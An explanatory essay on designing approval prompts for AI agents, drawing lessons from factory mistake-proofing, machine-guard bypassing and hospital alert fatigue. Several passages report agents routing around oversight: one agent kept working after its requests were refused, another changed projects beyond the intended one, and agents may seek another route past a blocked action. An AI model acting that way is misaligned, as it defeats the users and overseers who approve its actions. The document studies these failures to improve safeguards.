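# Designing the approval prompts through which people oversee AI agents

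## How AI agents ask for approval and how approvals fail

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer or an online service. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space can delete files itself, whereas a chatbot would explain how to do it. Each action that an agent asks to perform, such as running a command or sending an email, is a tool call. Some tool calls destroy data, spend money or send private information to strangers, so most agent products can halt the agent before such a call until a person answers an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or deny the call. People often answer these prompts with only a glance and a click.

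### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to clear old reports out of a project. The agent looks through the files and proposes a tool call that would run `rm -r reports/2023`, which deletes that folder and everything inside it. At this point the command is only text, and the software around the model determines whether it runs.

Claude Code, a coding agent, takes up to six steps to decide whether a tool call can run, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. First, it runs any hooks, which are small checking programs that a developer can attach and that can deny the call outright. Second, it checks for deny rules, which block any matching call even in the mode that skips most permission checks. Third, it checks for ask rules, which send any matching call to a person. The fourth step applies the session's permission mode. One mode approves nearly every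 call that gets this far, another approves file edits and deletions inside the working folder, and the default mode passes the call to the next step. The fifth step looks for an allow rule, a standing instruction that lets a class of actions run without asking. If none of these steps settles the call, the sixth is to ask the person.

So the agent may delete the old reports without asking anyone, depending on the product and its settings. In the standard setup described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex runs commands inside the working folder automatically but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. The code editor VS Code is stricter about deletion. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists `rm` among the risky commands that need approval by default, while common read-only commands run freely. *Run Modes*, a guide to the code editor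 Cursor, lists a separate protection against automatic file deletion, which can force a prompt even where the agent would otherwise proceed.

If a prompt appears in VS Code, it shows the tool's name and inputs. The default answer for a terminal command is "Allow Once". A menu beside it offers broader permissions, including "Always Allow", so a single click in the middle of a task can create a rule that lasts into future sessions. If the person allows the call, the software runs it and returns the result to the agent. After a denial, the agent often looks for another way to finish the job.

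Sometimes nobody answers an approval prompt. A fail-safe default is a setting that leads to the less harmful outcome in cases of doubt, silence or failure, which here means the files stay where they are. Claude Code has a mode for unattended work that denies every action that would otherwise prompt for approval.

### Three ways to arrange permission

Asking about each action is the most direct arrangement. The user can also set limits or rules in advance, or a second model can do the reviewing. Most products mix these. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026 and counted how many offered each kind of control:

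| Control | Systems, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Limits on scope (folders, tools, networks) | 16 |
| Approval of actions while the agent works | 15 |
| Written rules | 14 |
| A model's check of each action against the user's request | 0 |

The counts overlap because one product can offer several controls. The researchers worked mainly from public documentation, so they may have missed undisclosed checks. The count of zero also depends on how the category is defined, because their appendix lists a product, CrewAI, in which a second model audits outputs.

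Limits set in advance vary in strength. OpenAI separates the sandbox, a technical boundary on what the agent's commands can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask. Commands run freely inside the boundary, and an attempt to cross it triggers a prompt. Rules written in plain language are much weaker, because often nothing enforces them except the agent's own interpretation. Wang and colleagues compare that to asking the agent to promise to behave. They also found that boundaries in most products widen during a session as users click "always allow", and rarely shrink again.

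The last row of the table went out of date almost immediately. An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. OpenAI released one for Codex in late April 2026 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). Cursor made one its recommended default on May 29, a week after retiring its "Ask Every Time" setting for new users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's reviewer became the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, and an update announced the same change for most Claude apps from late October. VS Code offers an automated reviewer as an option but keeps manual approval as the default.

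The reviewers from OpenAI and Anthropic weigh an action against what the user asked for, which undercuts Wang and colleagues' reading of their zero as a sign that the industry had learned to rely on human judgment. Wang and colleagues also argue that a request leaves out things only the user knows, and that a more capable model cannot recover them. That argument holds up better, and the design of the new products partly supports it. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after its reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Cursor shows a prompt when the agent wants to go ahead despite a block. People therefore see fewer prompts, and the ones they see are probably harder.

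Users cannot always tell which arrangement applies. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the products tended to make users choose between frequent prompts and model review that they could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, they selected "Needs approval" for an email tool, but Claude created a draft without asking. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder.

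### Approval rate and catch rate

Any answer to an approval prompt falls into one of four boxes.

| | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Missed harm | Caught harm |
| Harmless request | Work goes ahead | False refusal |

The approval rate is the share of all requests, good and bad, that reviewers allow. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that they refuse. A false refusal is the refusal of a harmless, wanted request.

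It is easy to read a high approval rate as proof of carelessness, and it isn't one. Take 1,000 requests of which ten are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and nothing else, for an approval rate of 99% and a catch rate of 100%. A hopeless reviewer allows all ten and refuses thirty harmless requests out of misplaced suspicion. That reviewer's approval rate is lower, at 97%, and the catch rate is zero. In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, the catch rate is *c* and the rate of false refusals among harmless requests is *f*, then

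approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

When the share of harmful requests, *p*, is small, the catch rate, *c*, hardly affects the approval rate. If one request in a hundred is harmful, going from catching none of the harmful requests to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by one percentage point. To measure a catch rate, researchers need requests they already know to be harmful, which usually means planting them. Anthropic has published a 97% approval rate among Claude Code users and a 13.6% catch rate among paid testers, neither of which could have been calculated from the other.

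The table also doesn't show how "harmful" was defined. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates actions that the task required from overreach, which is when an agent goes beyond what the user asked for. It also classifies actions by whether the participant wanted that kind of action to run automatically, only after a question, or never. These two standards can conflict, because a task may require a payment that the user would still have wanted to see first. A catch rate means little unless the researcher says which standard they used to sort the requests into rows.

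### Four ways an approval fails

The most common worry is rubber-stamping, which means approving a request without examining it enough to tell whether it is good or bad. Habituation, the weakening of a response to something seen repeatedly, makes rubber-stamping more likely. A similar problem in hospitals is alarm fatigue, in which staff respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many false or unimportant ones.

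Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request. These are volunteers describing themselves, so people probably read requests less carefully than the figures suggest. Inattention also produces slips, in which people do something other than what they intended, such as pressing "Allow" when they meant to press "Deny".

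A person can read a prompt carefully and still not understand it, so telling users to pay more attention doesn't help. The command `find reports -mtime +365 -delete` deletes everything in the reports folder that hasn't been modified for more than a year. With the last two parts swapped, `find reports -delete -mtime +365` deletes everything in the folder, because the program works through its instructions from left to right. Many careful people would approve either version. Wang and colleagues judge that raw command text is usually enough for technical users but not for others, and some products in their survey showed only a request to allow the action. More helpful displays, such as a view of which lines of a file will change, mostly accompanied file edits and were missing from the one-line commands that make up most prompts.

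A person can read and understand a prompt and still approve the wrong action because the prompt omits or misstates an important fact. For example, the command `rm -r reports/2023` clearly deletes a folder, but it would not show that the folder holds the only copy of something the auditors will want next month. Approving it would then be a mistake in the technical sense, which means intending the wrong action rather than carrying out the right one badly. In the experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the conventional prompt used as a baseline omitted the details of the call, the policy that applied, the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequence. The last two omissions matter when each step is harmless alone but the combination is not. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, for instance, but not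 to email that file. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, one interviewee approved an action and then saw the agent do something different from what they had expected, and 62.6% of survey respondents had doubts about whether agents do what they claim to be doing.

Finally, a refusal can come too late. About half of the respondents (52.3%) check the result once the agent has finished, which works for a draft but not for an email that has already been sent. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and later found that it had changed others, which the permission allowed. A refusal may also fail to stop the agent. One practitioner refused several requests from Codex, after which it stopped asking and carried on working. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found a permitted route, but the practitioner could not tell. They suggest that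 products let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, so that "do not read my password file" can become "do nothing that needs my password".

### Two goals that pull against each other

A well-designed approval prompt should catch harmful actions without wasting attention on harmless ones. The simplest way to catch more harmful actions is to ask more often, but this also interrupts people for more harmless ones. Friction is the time and effort an interface requires before an action goes ahead, and it accumulates quickly. In one early test for Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), the agent stopped nine times for approval.

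Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the proportions with figures from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the remaining 720 would interrupt a person. The automated reviewer rejects seven of them. If it is right about those seven, a person reviewing the same 720 would see about a hundred harmless actions for every harmful one.

Prompts for harmless actions can lower the catch rate that prompts are meant to raise, because a person who has just approved a hundred routine requests gives less attention to the next. Some people stop answering prompts altogether. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to full access, where the environment enforces no rules, and that a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a computer can do. Counting the prompts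 shown would not measure these effects.

Engineers in older fields have terms for the alternatives. Mistake-proofing means designing a process so that a given error is either impossible or immediately obvious. A forcing function blocks the next step until the person does something required, such as typing a folder's name before deleting it. A soft stop is a warning the user can override, such as an ordinary approval prompt. A hard stop is a block the user cannot lift alone. For example, an organization can disable the "Allow all" level in VS Code's enterprise settings, so that employees still see it in the menu but cannot select it.

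## Factory fixtures and machine guards: making the wrong action impossible

Factory engineers dealt with lapses of attention long before software designers did, and some of them gave up asking workers to concentrate harder. The best known is Shigeo Shingo (1909–1990), a Japanese industrial engineer who taught courses at Toyota from 1955.

One of his early cases involved a small switch with two push buttons. Each button needed a spring underneath, and workers sometimes forgot one. *A Brief Tutorial*, by Grout and Downs, describes a remedy in which the worker counts two springs from a bin into a small dish before assembling the switch. If a spring remains in the dish at the end, the switch lacks one, and the worker can put it in immediately.

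Workers forget just as often with the dish, but they notice the omission while it is still easy to correct. Shingo accepted that people would make errors and tried to stop those errors from becoming product defects. Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024) quotes a complaint from his book that supervisors who tell workers to pay more attention expect them to work "as if they possessed divine infallibility".

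Baudin (2014), in *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, objects that the dish adds a handling step. The worker spends a few seconds on every switch to catch a rare omission, and someone in a hurry could still overlook the leftover spring. Approval prompts have the same drawback.

Engineers call such a device a poka-yoke, from Japanese words for an inadvertent mistake and for prevention. Shingo originally called it *bakayoke*, or "foolproofing". He dates the change to around 1963, when Arakawa Auto Body installed a device that kept workers from welding seat parts on backwards. When a department head explained to a part-time employee that workers sometimes mixed up the left- and right-hand parts, she burst into tears, asked "Have I really been such a fool?" and stayed home the next day. *Mistake-Proofing Mistakes* (Hamilton, 2020) gives another version, in which Shingo rebuked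 managers at Panasonic for using the older word. Whichever version is right, the new name implies that anyone could make the error, and so that whoever designs the process should prevent it.

### Detecting an error and responding to it

Shingo grouped these devices by how they detect an error. The contact method checks a physical property, such as shape or size. Grout and Downs describe an example from General Motors, where a machine welded nuts to metal panels. The nuts arrived underneath the panel, out of the operator's sight, and the machine would run even when a nut was missing. Engineers threaded an insulated wire through the electrode so that current could flow only through a nut, and the machine stayed idle without one.

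The fixed-value method checks a number. Examples are the dish of springs and a counter that confirms the right number of welds.

The motion-step method checks that the steps of a job happen, and in the right order. *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes*, a handbook from the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), describes a similar system in a warehouse. A light comes on above each bin that holds part of a customer's order and goes off when the worker takes the item. An alarm sounds if the worker reaches into the wrong bin, and the packing station will not run until all the lights are off. Omitted parts fell from 400 to 2 per million, and workers filled orders much faster than they had from paper lists.

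Shingo also separated control devices, which stop the process, from warning devices, which alert the worker and let the process continue. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, the opening chapter of the AHRQ handbook, prefers control devices because they require less attention and leave less to the user's discretion.

An approval prompt stops the agent, but it is a soft stop, so like a warning, it relies on the person's attention. The General Motors welder doesn't, because the operator never has to confirm that there is a nut.

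### Forcing functions and the stop cord

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about the design of everyday objects, popularized the term "forcing function" and described three kinds. All three have possible counterparts in agent software.

| Kind | What it does | Physical example | Possible use with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Allows a step only when another step or condition is complete | A microwave oven runs only with its door shut | A deletion runs only after a backup exists |
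| Lock-in | Keeps an operation going until it can end safely | A computer's power button lets the machine save its files before the power goes off | An interrupted file transfer finishes or reverses itself |
| Lockout | Keeps people away from a dangerous place or action | A gate on the ground-floor landing stops people fleeing a fire from running on to the basement | The agent's password does not open the live database |

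Lock-ins need the most caution here. A user who presses "Stop" usually wants the agent to stop immediately, so a lock-in should cover only the few seconds in which stopping would leave something half-written.

Toyota applied the same thinking to whole production lines under the name *jidoka*, which roughly means automation with a human touch. An early example was Sakichi Toyoda's loom, which stopped by itself when a thread broke, so nobody had to watch it for breakages. Workers on Toyota's assembly lines could also pull a cord when they saw a problem. The first pull calls the team leader while the line keeps moving, though people often describe it as an instant stop. If they resolve the problem in time, a second pull keeps the line running, and otherwise the line stops.

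The cord therefore has a fail-safe default. If the team leader is busy or absent, the line stops, so a faulty car doesn't continue down it. An agent could likewise ask for help early, carry on with harmless work, and halt at a fixed point if no answer arrives.

Under jidoka, a stop also leads to an investigation of the cause, and often to a new mistake-proofing device. Most agent products have no equivalent step. A user may approve the same kind of request forty times without anyone asking why the agent needs that access, or whether narrower access would be enough.

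### Why workers bypass machine guards

Workers often disable machine guards, even though the guards protect them. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) investigated how often this happens and why, on behalf of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

One questionnaire collected estimates from 940 people connected with metalworking firms, about two thirds of them safety inspectors or specialists. A second recorded 202 actual cases of bypassed guards. Inspectors filled it in when they found a bypassed guard on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out, and they interviewed the machine's operator where possible.

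The 940 respondents to a survey reported in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) estimated, on average, that workers had bypassed just under 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. In the questionnaire, which DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella association, publishes with the German report, respondents gave only the percentage they believed to be right. Safety specialists employed by the firms estimated just under a third. Nobody counted guards across a random sample of factories, so the true share could be well above or below either estimate.

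The 202 cases all began with a bypass, so they cannot show how common bypassing is, but they help explain it. According to the full DGUV report, a bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters needed no specially made or purchased tool. On many guards, a metal key attached to the door operates a switch when the door closes. Workers would insert a loose key into the switch so that the machine registered the door as closed while it was open. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to bypass the guard.

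The operators' reasons were mostly practical. About a quarter said the work went faster without the guard, and a similar share wanted a better view of the work. Where workers had bypassed a guard for setup or automatic running, roughly 30 to 40% of the machines had no safe way to do the job with the guard in place. People have a reason to remove a guard that impedes their work, and they will almost certainly remove it if it makes a necessary task impossible.

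When workers had disabled a guard for a particular task, they left it disabled for automatic running in 69% of cases, even though nine in ten bypasses were quick to reverse. Operators also rated the hazard lower than inspectors did, at an average of 2.5 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). The researchers suggest that each uneventful day at a bypassed machine makes it seem safer. Accidents or near accidents had occurred on about a fifth of the machines, although the bypass was not necessarily the cause.

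A later survey suggests that the problem has persisted. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* gathered estimates from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. They put the share of machines with a bypassed safeguard at 27.2% across all industries and 39.6% in wood and metalworking. The overall figure is hard to compare with the earlier 37% because it covers more industries and counts machines rather than protective devices. The wood and metalworking figure is a closer comparison and shows little sign of progress.

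In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less. With a light barrier, workers don't have to open and close a door every time. But light barriers are also harder to defeat with simple tools, and the surveys cannot separate the two explanations.

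Respondents whose managers tolerated bypassing reported it on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% where managers did not tolerate it. This is weak evidence that tolerance causes bypassing, because the same person supplied both answers, but it would be surprising if tolerance had no effect.

### Building fixtures for an agent

Limiting an agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can work much like a fixture that the wrong part does not fit. Suppose an agent is testing changes to an online shop, and the developer gives it a credential for a copy of the customer database but none for the live one. If the agent tries to delete every customer in the live database, the database server rejects the command, even if the developer is tired and clicks "Allow". This protection can fail if the agent can reach other credentials. A password for the live database in a settings file that the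 agent can read is equivalent to the loose key in the guard switch.

An email tool can apply the contact method to its recipient field by accepting only addresses in the company directory, so it rejects a mistyped or invented address before sending anything. With the fixed-value method, if the user asks for invitations to 12 people, the tool can halt before it sends a thirteenth.

An interlock can block a deletion until a backup exists. It should check the backup itself, as the General Motors wire checks for the nut, rather than rely on the agent's report. Before allowing the deletion, the software could require a recent copy of the same data and test that the copy opens.

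Such checks can fail without anyone noticing. AHRQ describes two women who died in January 2002 during the same routine heart procedure in the same room, after staff unknowingly gave them nitrous oxide instead of oxygen. Pins on the oxygen regulator should have kept it out of the nitrous oxide outlet, but one had broken off. The handbook speculates that staff looked less carefully at the outlets because they trusted the pins. It proposes a regulator whose pins must press the gas supply open, so that no gas would flow if a pin broke. By the same logic, the deletion should not run if the software cannot reach the backup store.

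The guard studies also suggest that people will bypass a safeguard if it is inconvenient. A developer who needs an hour to set up a test database will probably give the agent the password to the live one. If one command creates the test copy, the safe route is also the quick one, as it was for the warehouse workers with their lighted bins. Some jobs do need live access, just as some machine repairs need an open guard. The German researchers recommended a separate operating mode for such work, such as one in which the tool moves slowly while the operator holds down a switch. The equivalent for an agent could be a credential that gives access to a single table and expires after half an hour. The expiry matters because most of the factory workers who disabled a guard for one task left it disabled afterwards.

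A refusal also needs to identify the check that caused it. AHRQ describes Metal Molder, a 1997 toy that let children cast small charms from molten metal. It had so many safety locks that children could not work out which one had stopped it. If an agent's tool returns the same "permission denied" for a missing backup and a forbidden recipient, the user may well turn off both checks to get past one of them.

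### Where the factory analogy breaks down

The company that welds seats knows which part belongs on the left before the shift begins. According to *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, any designer has to know the correct intention before the action to build a device that blocks everything else. Shingo's method therefore works better on slips than on mistakes in the technical sense, and the chapter suggests that "slip-proofing" might have been a better translation.

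For an agent, the correct action depends on what the user meant. Checking an address against the company directory catches a misspelling, but not a message addressed to the wrong person named Anna. A backup interlock makes a deletion recoverable, but it doesn't settle whether "old reports" means those from before last year or those that nobody has opened lately. An agent may also misread the request and then carry out its misreading without error, and a device that checks individual steps won't catch that mistake.

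An agent's tasks also vary much more than a factory's. A welding fixture is worth building because it is used on thousands of identical seats, whereas a coding agent may run dozens of commands in an afternoon that nobody has run in quite that form before. Nobody can build a fixture for each command, so it makes more sense to build them for the few kinds of action that recur and do the most damage, such as deleting data, sending messages and paying money.

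Unlike a metal part, an agent often looks for another way to do what was refused. If the software blocks only commands that contain the word "delete", an agent might overwrite the file with an empty one. Designers therefore need to block the outcome where it would occur, for instance by giving the agent read-only access to the files.

Fixtures can still limit the harm from a misunderstood request, since a wrong deletion matters less when a copy exists. They can also take over checks that people do badly, such as comparing an address letter by letter, which leaves fewer questions for the approval prompt. The remaining questions are mostly about what the user wants, and no fixture can answer those. Doctors who order drugs on a computer face a similar difficulty, because the right dose depends on the patient. Hospitals have tested forcing functions on the ordering screens.

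## Hospital alerts: too many warnings, retyped confirmations and hard stops

Hospital staff receive constant warnings. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat or breathing looks wrong, and ordering software shows an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. The software also records what staff do next, which has let researchers test different warnings on thousands of clinicians, sometimes in randomized trials. Those trials provide unusually good evidence on whether a confirmation step prevents errors and how much time it takes.

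### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every alarm from the bedside monitors of five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

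Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, comparing each with the patient's heart tracing and other signals, and judged 88.8% of them false. Even brushing one's teeth can disturb the electrodes enough to produce a signal that looks like a deadly rhythm. One patient, whose heartbeat registered only weakly on most of the electrodes, accounted for 45% of the alarms, so the overall figure partly reflects an unusual case. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

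Some alarms were useless even when correct. Accelerated ventricular rhythm, for example, needs no drug treatment in hospital under clinical guidelines. The manufacturer had set the alarm for it to appear as silent text, but the hospital had changed it to two beeps. It sounded 4,361 times that month, and 95% of those alarms were false. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, while the standard alarm went off above 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and that patient's monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

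Important alarms were rare. Ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, needs treatment if it lasts 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device was correcting the problem, the monitors gave 12 true alarms for episodes that long during the month, all of them life-threatening.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded, so they documented the conditions for alarm fatigue but not its effect. They also recount a death at another hospital that the press reported in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms had sounded before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue but have not established how strong the relationship is.

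Newer devices still have the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, includes 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them, and staff in some hospitals had deliberately disabled alarms.

### False alarms and repeated alarms

People tire of false alarms because there is no danger, and of repeated alarms, even correct ones, because they have already dealt with them.

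Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied repeated alerts using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as reminders to offer a vaccine, and about 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Roughly a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

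The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. On that estimate, a clinician for whom 40% of reminders were repeats would accept about a third fewer than one for whom 20% were. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

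The evidence on drug alerts is much weaker, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. Once clinicians had dismissed a drug alert for a patient, they dismissed its repeats 99.9% of the time. Many of those dismissals were probably right, since a doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider at every renewal. Ancker and colleagues could not separate the sensible dismissals from the careless ones, and the clinicians they compared may have had patients who differed in ways the records did not show.

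They also looked for habituation, which should make acceptance of a new reminder start high and then decline. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The hospital evidence on habituation is therefore mixed. Experiments with computer dialogs have measured it more directly.

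False alarms and repeated alerts need different remedies. Reducing false alarms requires better detection or better limits, such as a threshold of 150 for the patient whose heart rate sat just above 130. To reduce repeats, the software has to remember the answer. Neither remedy guarantees that staff will pay attention. Ancker and colleagues mention a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, but its pharmacists still overrode 86% of the remaining alerts, down from 93%.

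Approval prompts for agents are more like the repeated alerts. When an agent asks for the fortieth time to run a project's tests, the request is genuine, but the user made that decision long ago. An allow rule stops the repetition but often covers more than the user considered. Someone who has approved one deletion in a temporary folder has not thought about deletions in general. Remembering the approval only for the same command in the same folder, and only until the task ends, would remove most of the repetition while giving up much less of the protection.

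Timing also affects how people respond to alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record. One participant said they opened a record with a specific goal, and updating the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority at that moment. If a coding agent asked at the start of a session for every permission it might need, users would probably dismiss those requests just as quickly.

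### Alarm limits in the process industry

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations had too many alarms long before hospitals started counting theirs. Their engineers responded by restricting what could be an alarm. ISA-18.2, an alarm management standard from the International Society of Automation, limits alarms to signals of abnormal conditions that require a timely response from the operator. Before adding an alarm, engineers write down its likely cause, what the operator should do, how much time there is to do it, and what will happen if the operator doesn't act. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the information can go on a display or in a log instead of triggering an alarm.

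The standard also treats an average total of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable, and about twice that rate as the most an operator can manage. A nurse looking after two of the beds in San Francisco would have heard an alarm roughly every four minutes, which exceeds even the higher rate. The alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm would have failed the standard much earlier, at the step of writing down what the nurse should do in response.

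Engineers use the benchmark to judge the alarm system as a whole, not to silence the seventh alarm in an hour. When the rate is too high, they look for the few alarms that go off most and correct the causes. A limit on approval prompts would have to work the same way. An agent that needs thirty approvals an hour probably has badly drawn boundaries, and automatically approving everything after the sixth request would be the wrong response.

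The written response is just as easy to apply to agent prompts. For each kind of prompt, the designer would record what the user should check and what finding should lead them to refuse. For a payment to a new recipient, the user can compare the name and amount with the invoice. For a command that lists the files in a project folder, it is hard to think of anything the user could find that would lead them to refuse, so the designer should remove that prompt.

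### Retyping the patient's details

A doctor using ordering software can choose the right drug and dose but enter them in the wrong patient's record. This is a slip, since the doctor knows who needs the drug. Hospitals used to rely on staff to report such errors. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, one study found an average of nine reports per hospital per year.

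Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, used ordering records to count orders placed for the wrong patient. Their software looks for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and then places the same order for a different patient within the next ten. It flagged 223 cases between May and August 2010, and 170 (76%) proved to be wrong-patient orders. Researchers checked by telephoning the clinicians, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. The same search of 2009 records from four hospitals gave an estimate of 5,246 wrong-patient orders, and about one clinician in six had placed at least one.

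The method, known as retract-and-reorder, counts near misses, which are errors that clinicians caught and corrected before they reached the patient (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*). It does not count errors that nobody notices. Researchers who use the measure assume that near misses and harmful errors arise in the same way, so a change that prevents one will prevent the other. They also have to assume that a new check does not alter how often clinicians notice their errors afterwards. If the check made clinicians overconfident, they would correct fewer errors, the count would fall, and the check would appear to work.

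An agent product could keep a similar count by recording each time a user approves an action, reverses it within ten minutes and then asks for the same action on a different target. This would measure real mishaps in ordinary use without planting harmful requests. However, it would miss the damage that matters most, which is damage the user did not notice or could not undo.

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomized trial from December 2010 to June 2011, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. A second group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. The third group had to type in the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen.

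Two other teams tested related checks without a randomized comparison. Green and colleagues (2015) showed doctors in five New York emergency departments a window with the patient's details, which they could not close for 2.5 seconds. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes the results. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a hospital in the Bronx where clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth.

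| Check | How the researchers tested it | Reduction in wrong-patient orders |
|---|---|---|
| One click to confirm the details on screen | Randomized trial | 16% |
| A window that stays open for at least 2.5 seconds | Before and after, five emergency departments | 30% |
| Retyping initials and year of birth | Before and after, one emergency department | 35% |
| Retyping initials, sex and age | Randomized trial | 41% |

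The comparison between clicking and retyping is the most reliable, because Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to the two checks. Clicking plausibly reduced the odds of an error by 2% to 28%, and retyping by 29% to 50%. The Bronx figure rests on very little data. The department averaged about four errors a week during an eight-week pilot, down from about six, for a total of roughly 32 instead of the 49 expected at the old rate.

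Retyping is usually thought to work because it makes clinicians retrieve a fact about the patient, whereas they can click without reading. This is plausible, but the trial does not prove it, because the delay may also help. Retyping takes longer, at an average of 6.6 seconds per session, and the New York doctors made fewer errors with a short delay and no typing. Clinicians in the Bronx said they often realized they had the wrong patient as soon as the window appeared, before they typed anything. They could also pass the check by mistake, because the window left the header of the wrong record visible and they could copy the initials and birth year from it.

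The evidence that the effect lasts comes from Green's study. According to The Hospitalist, the reduction was 30% at first and still 25% after two years. That is a small decline for something that doctors saw on every order, though other changes in the departments over those two years may have affected the result. Both tests of retyping were much shorter, so it is unclear whether clinicians would eventually type the initials as automatically as they click.

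### What a few seconds cost

NEJM Journal Watch puts the price of Green's check at 1.5 hours of physician time for each error averted. In general, if a check adds *t* seconds to every order, errors occur at a rate *r* without it, and it prevents a share *e* of them, then

time per error averted = *t* / (*r* × *e*).

In the emergency departments, the error rate fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, so the doctors must have spent about three seconds on each order. If errors were twenty times rarer, at one in 10,000 orders, spending three seconds on each order would take 30 hours per error prevented. The check would work no worse, but doctors would spend nearly all of that time on orders that were fine.

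Whether the check is worth 1.5 hours of doctors' time per error averted depends on how serious the errors are. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) gives the severity ratings from Adelman's work, in which 166 of the 5,246 errors were life-threatening. If the same 3% applied in Green's emergency departments, doctors would spend about 47 hours for each life-threatening error averted. Many hospitals would accept that. But the clinicians had caught the errors in these counts themselves, so the check's value also depends on how many unnoticed errors it prevents.

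The formula is a good reason not to put the same friction on every action an agent takes. Suppose a user must spend ten seconds typing a folder's name before each deletion, one deletion in 200 is wrong, and typing catches 40% of those. The user then spends 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, typing for each wrong deletion averted. That is worthwhile for files with no backup but absurd for files that the user can restore with one click.

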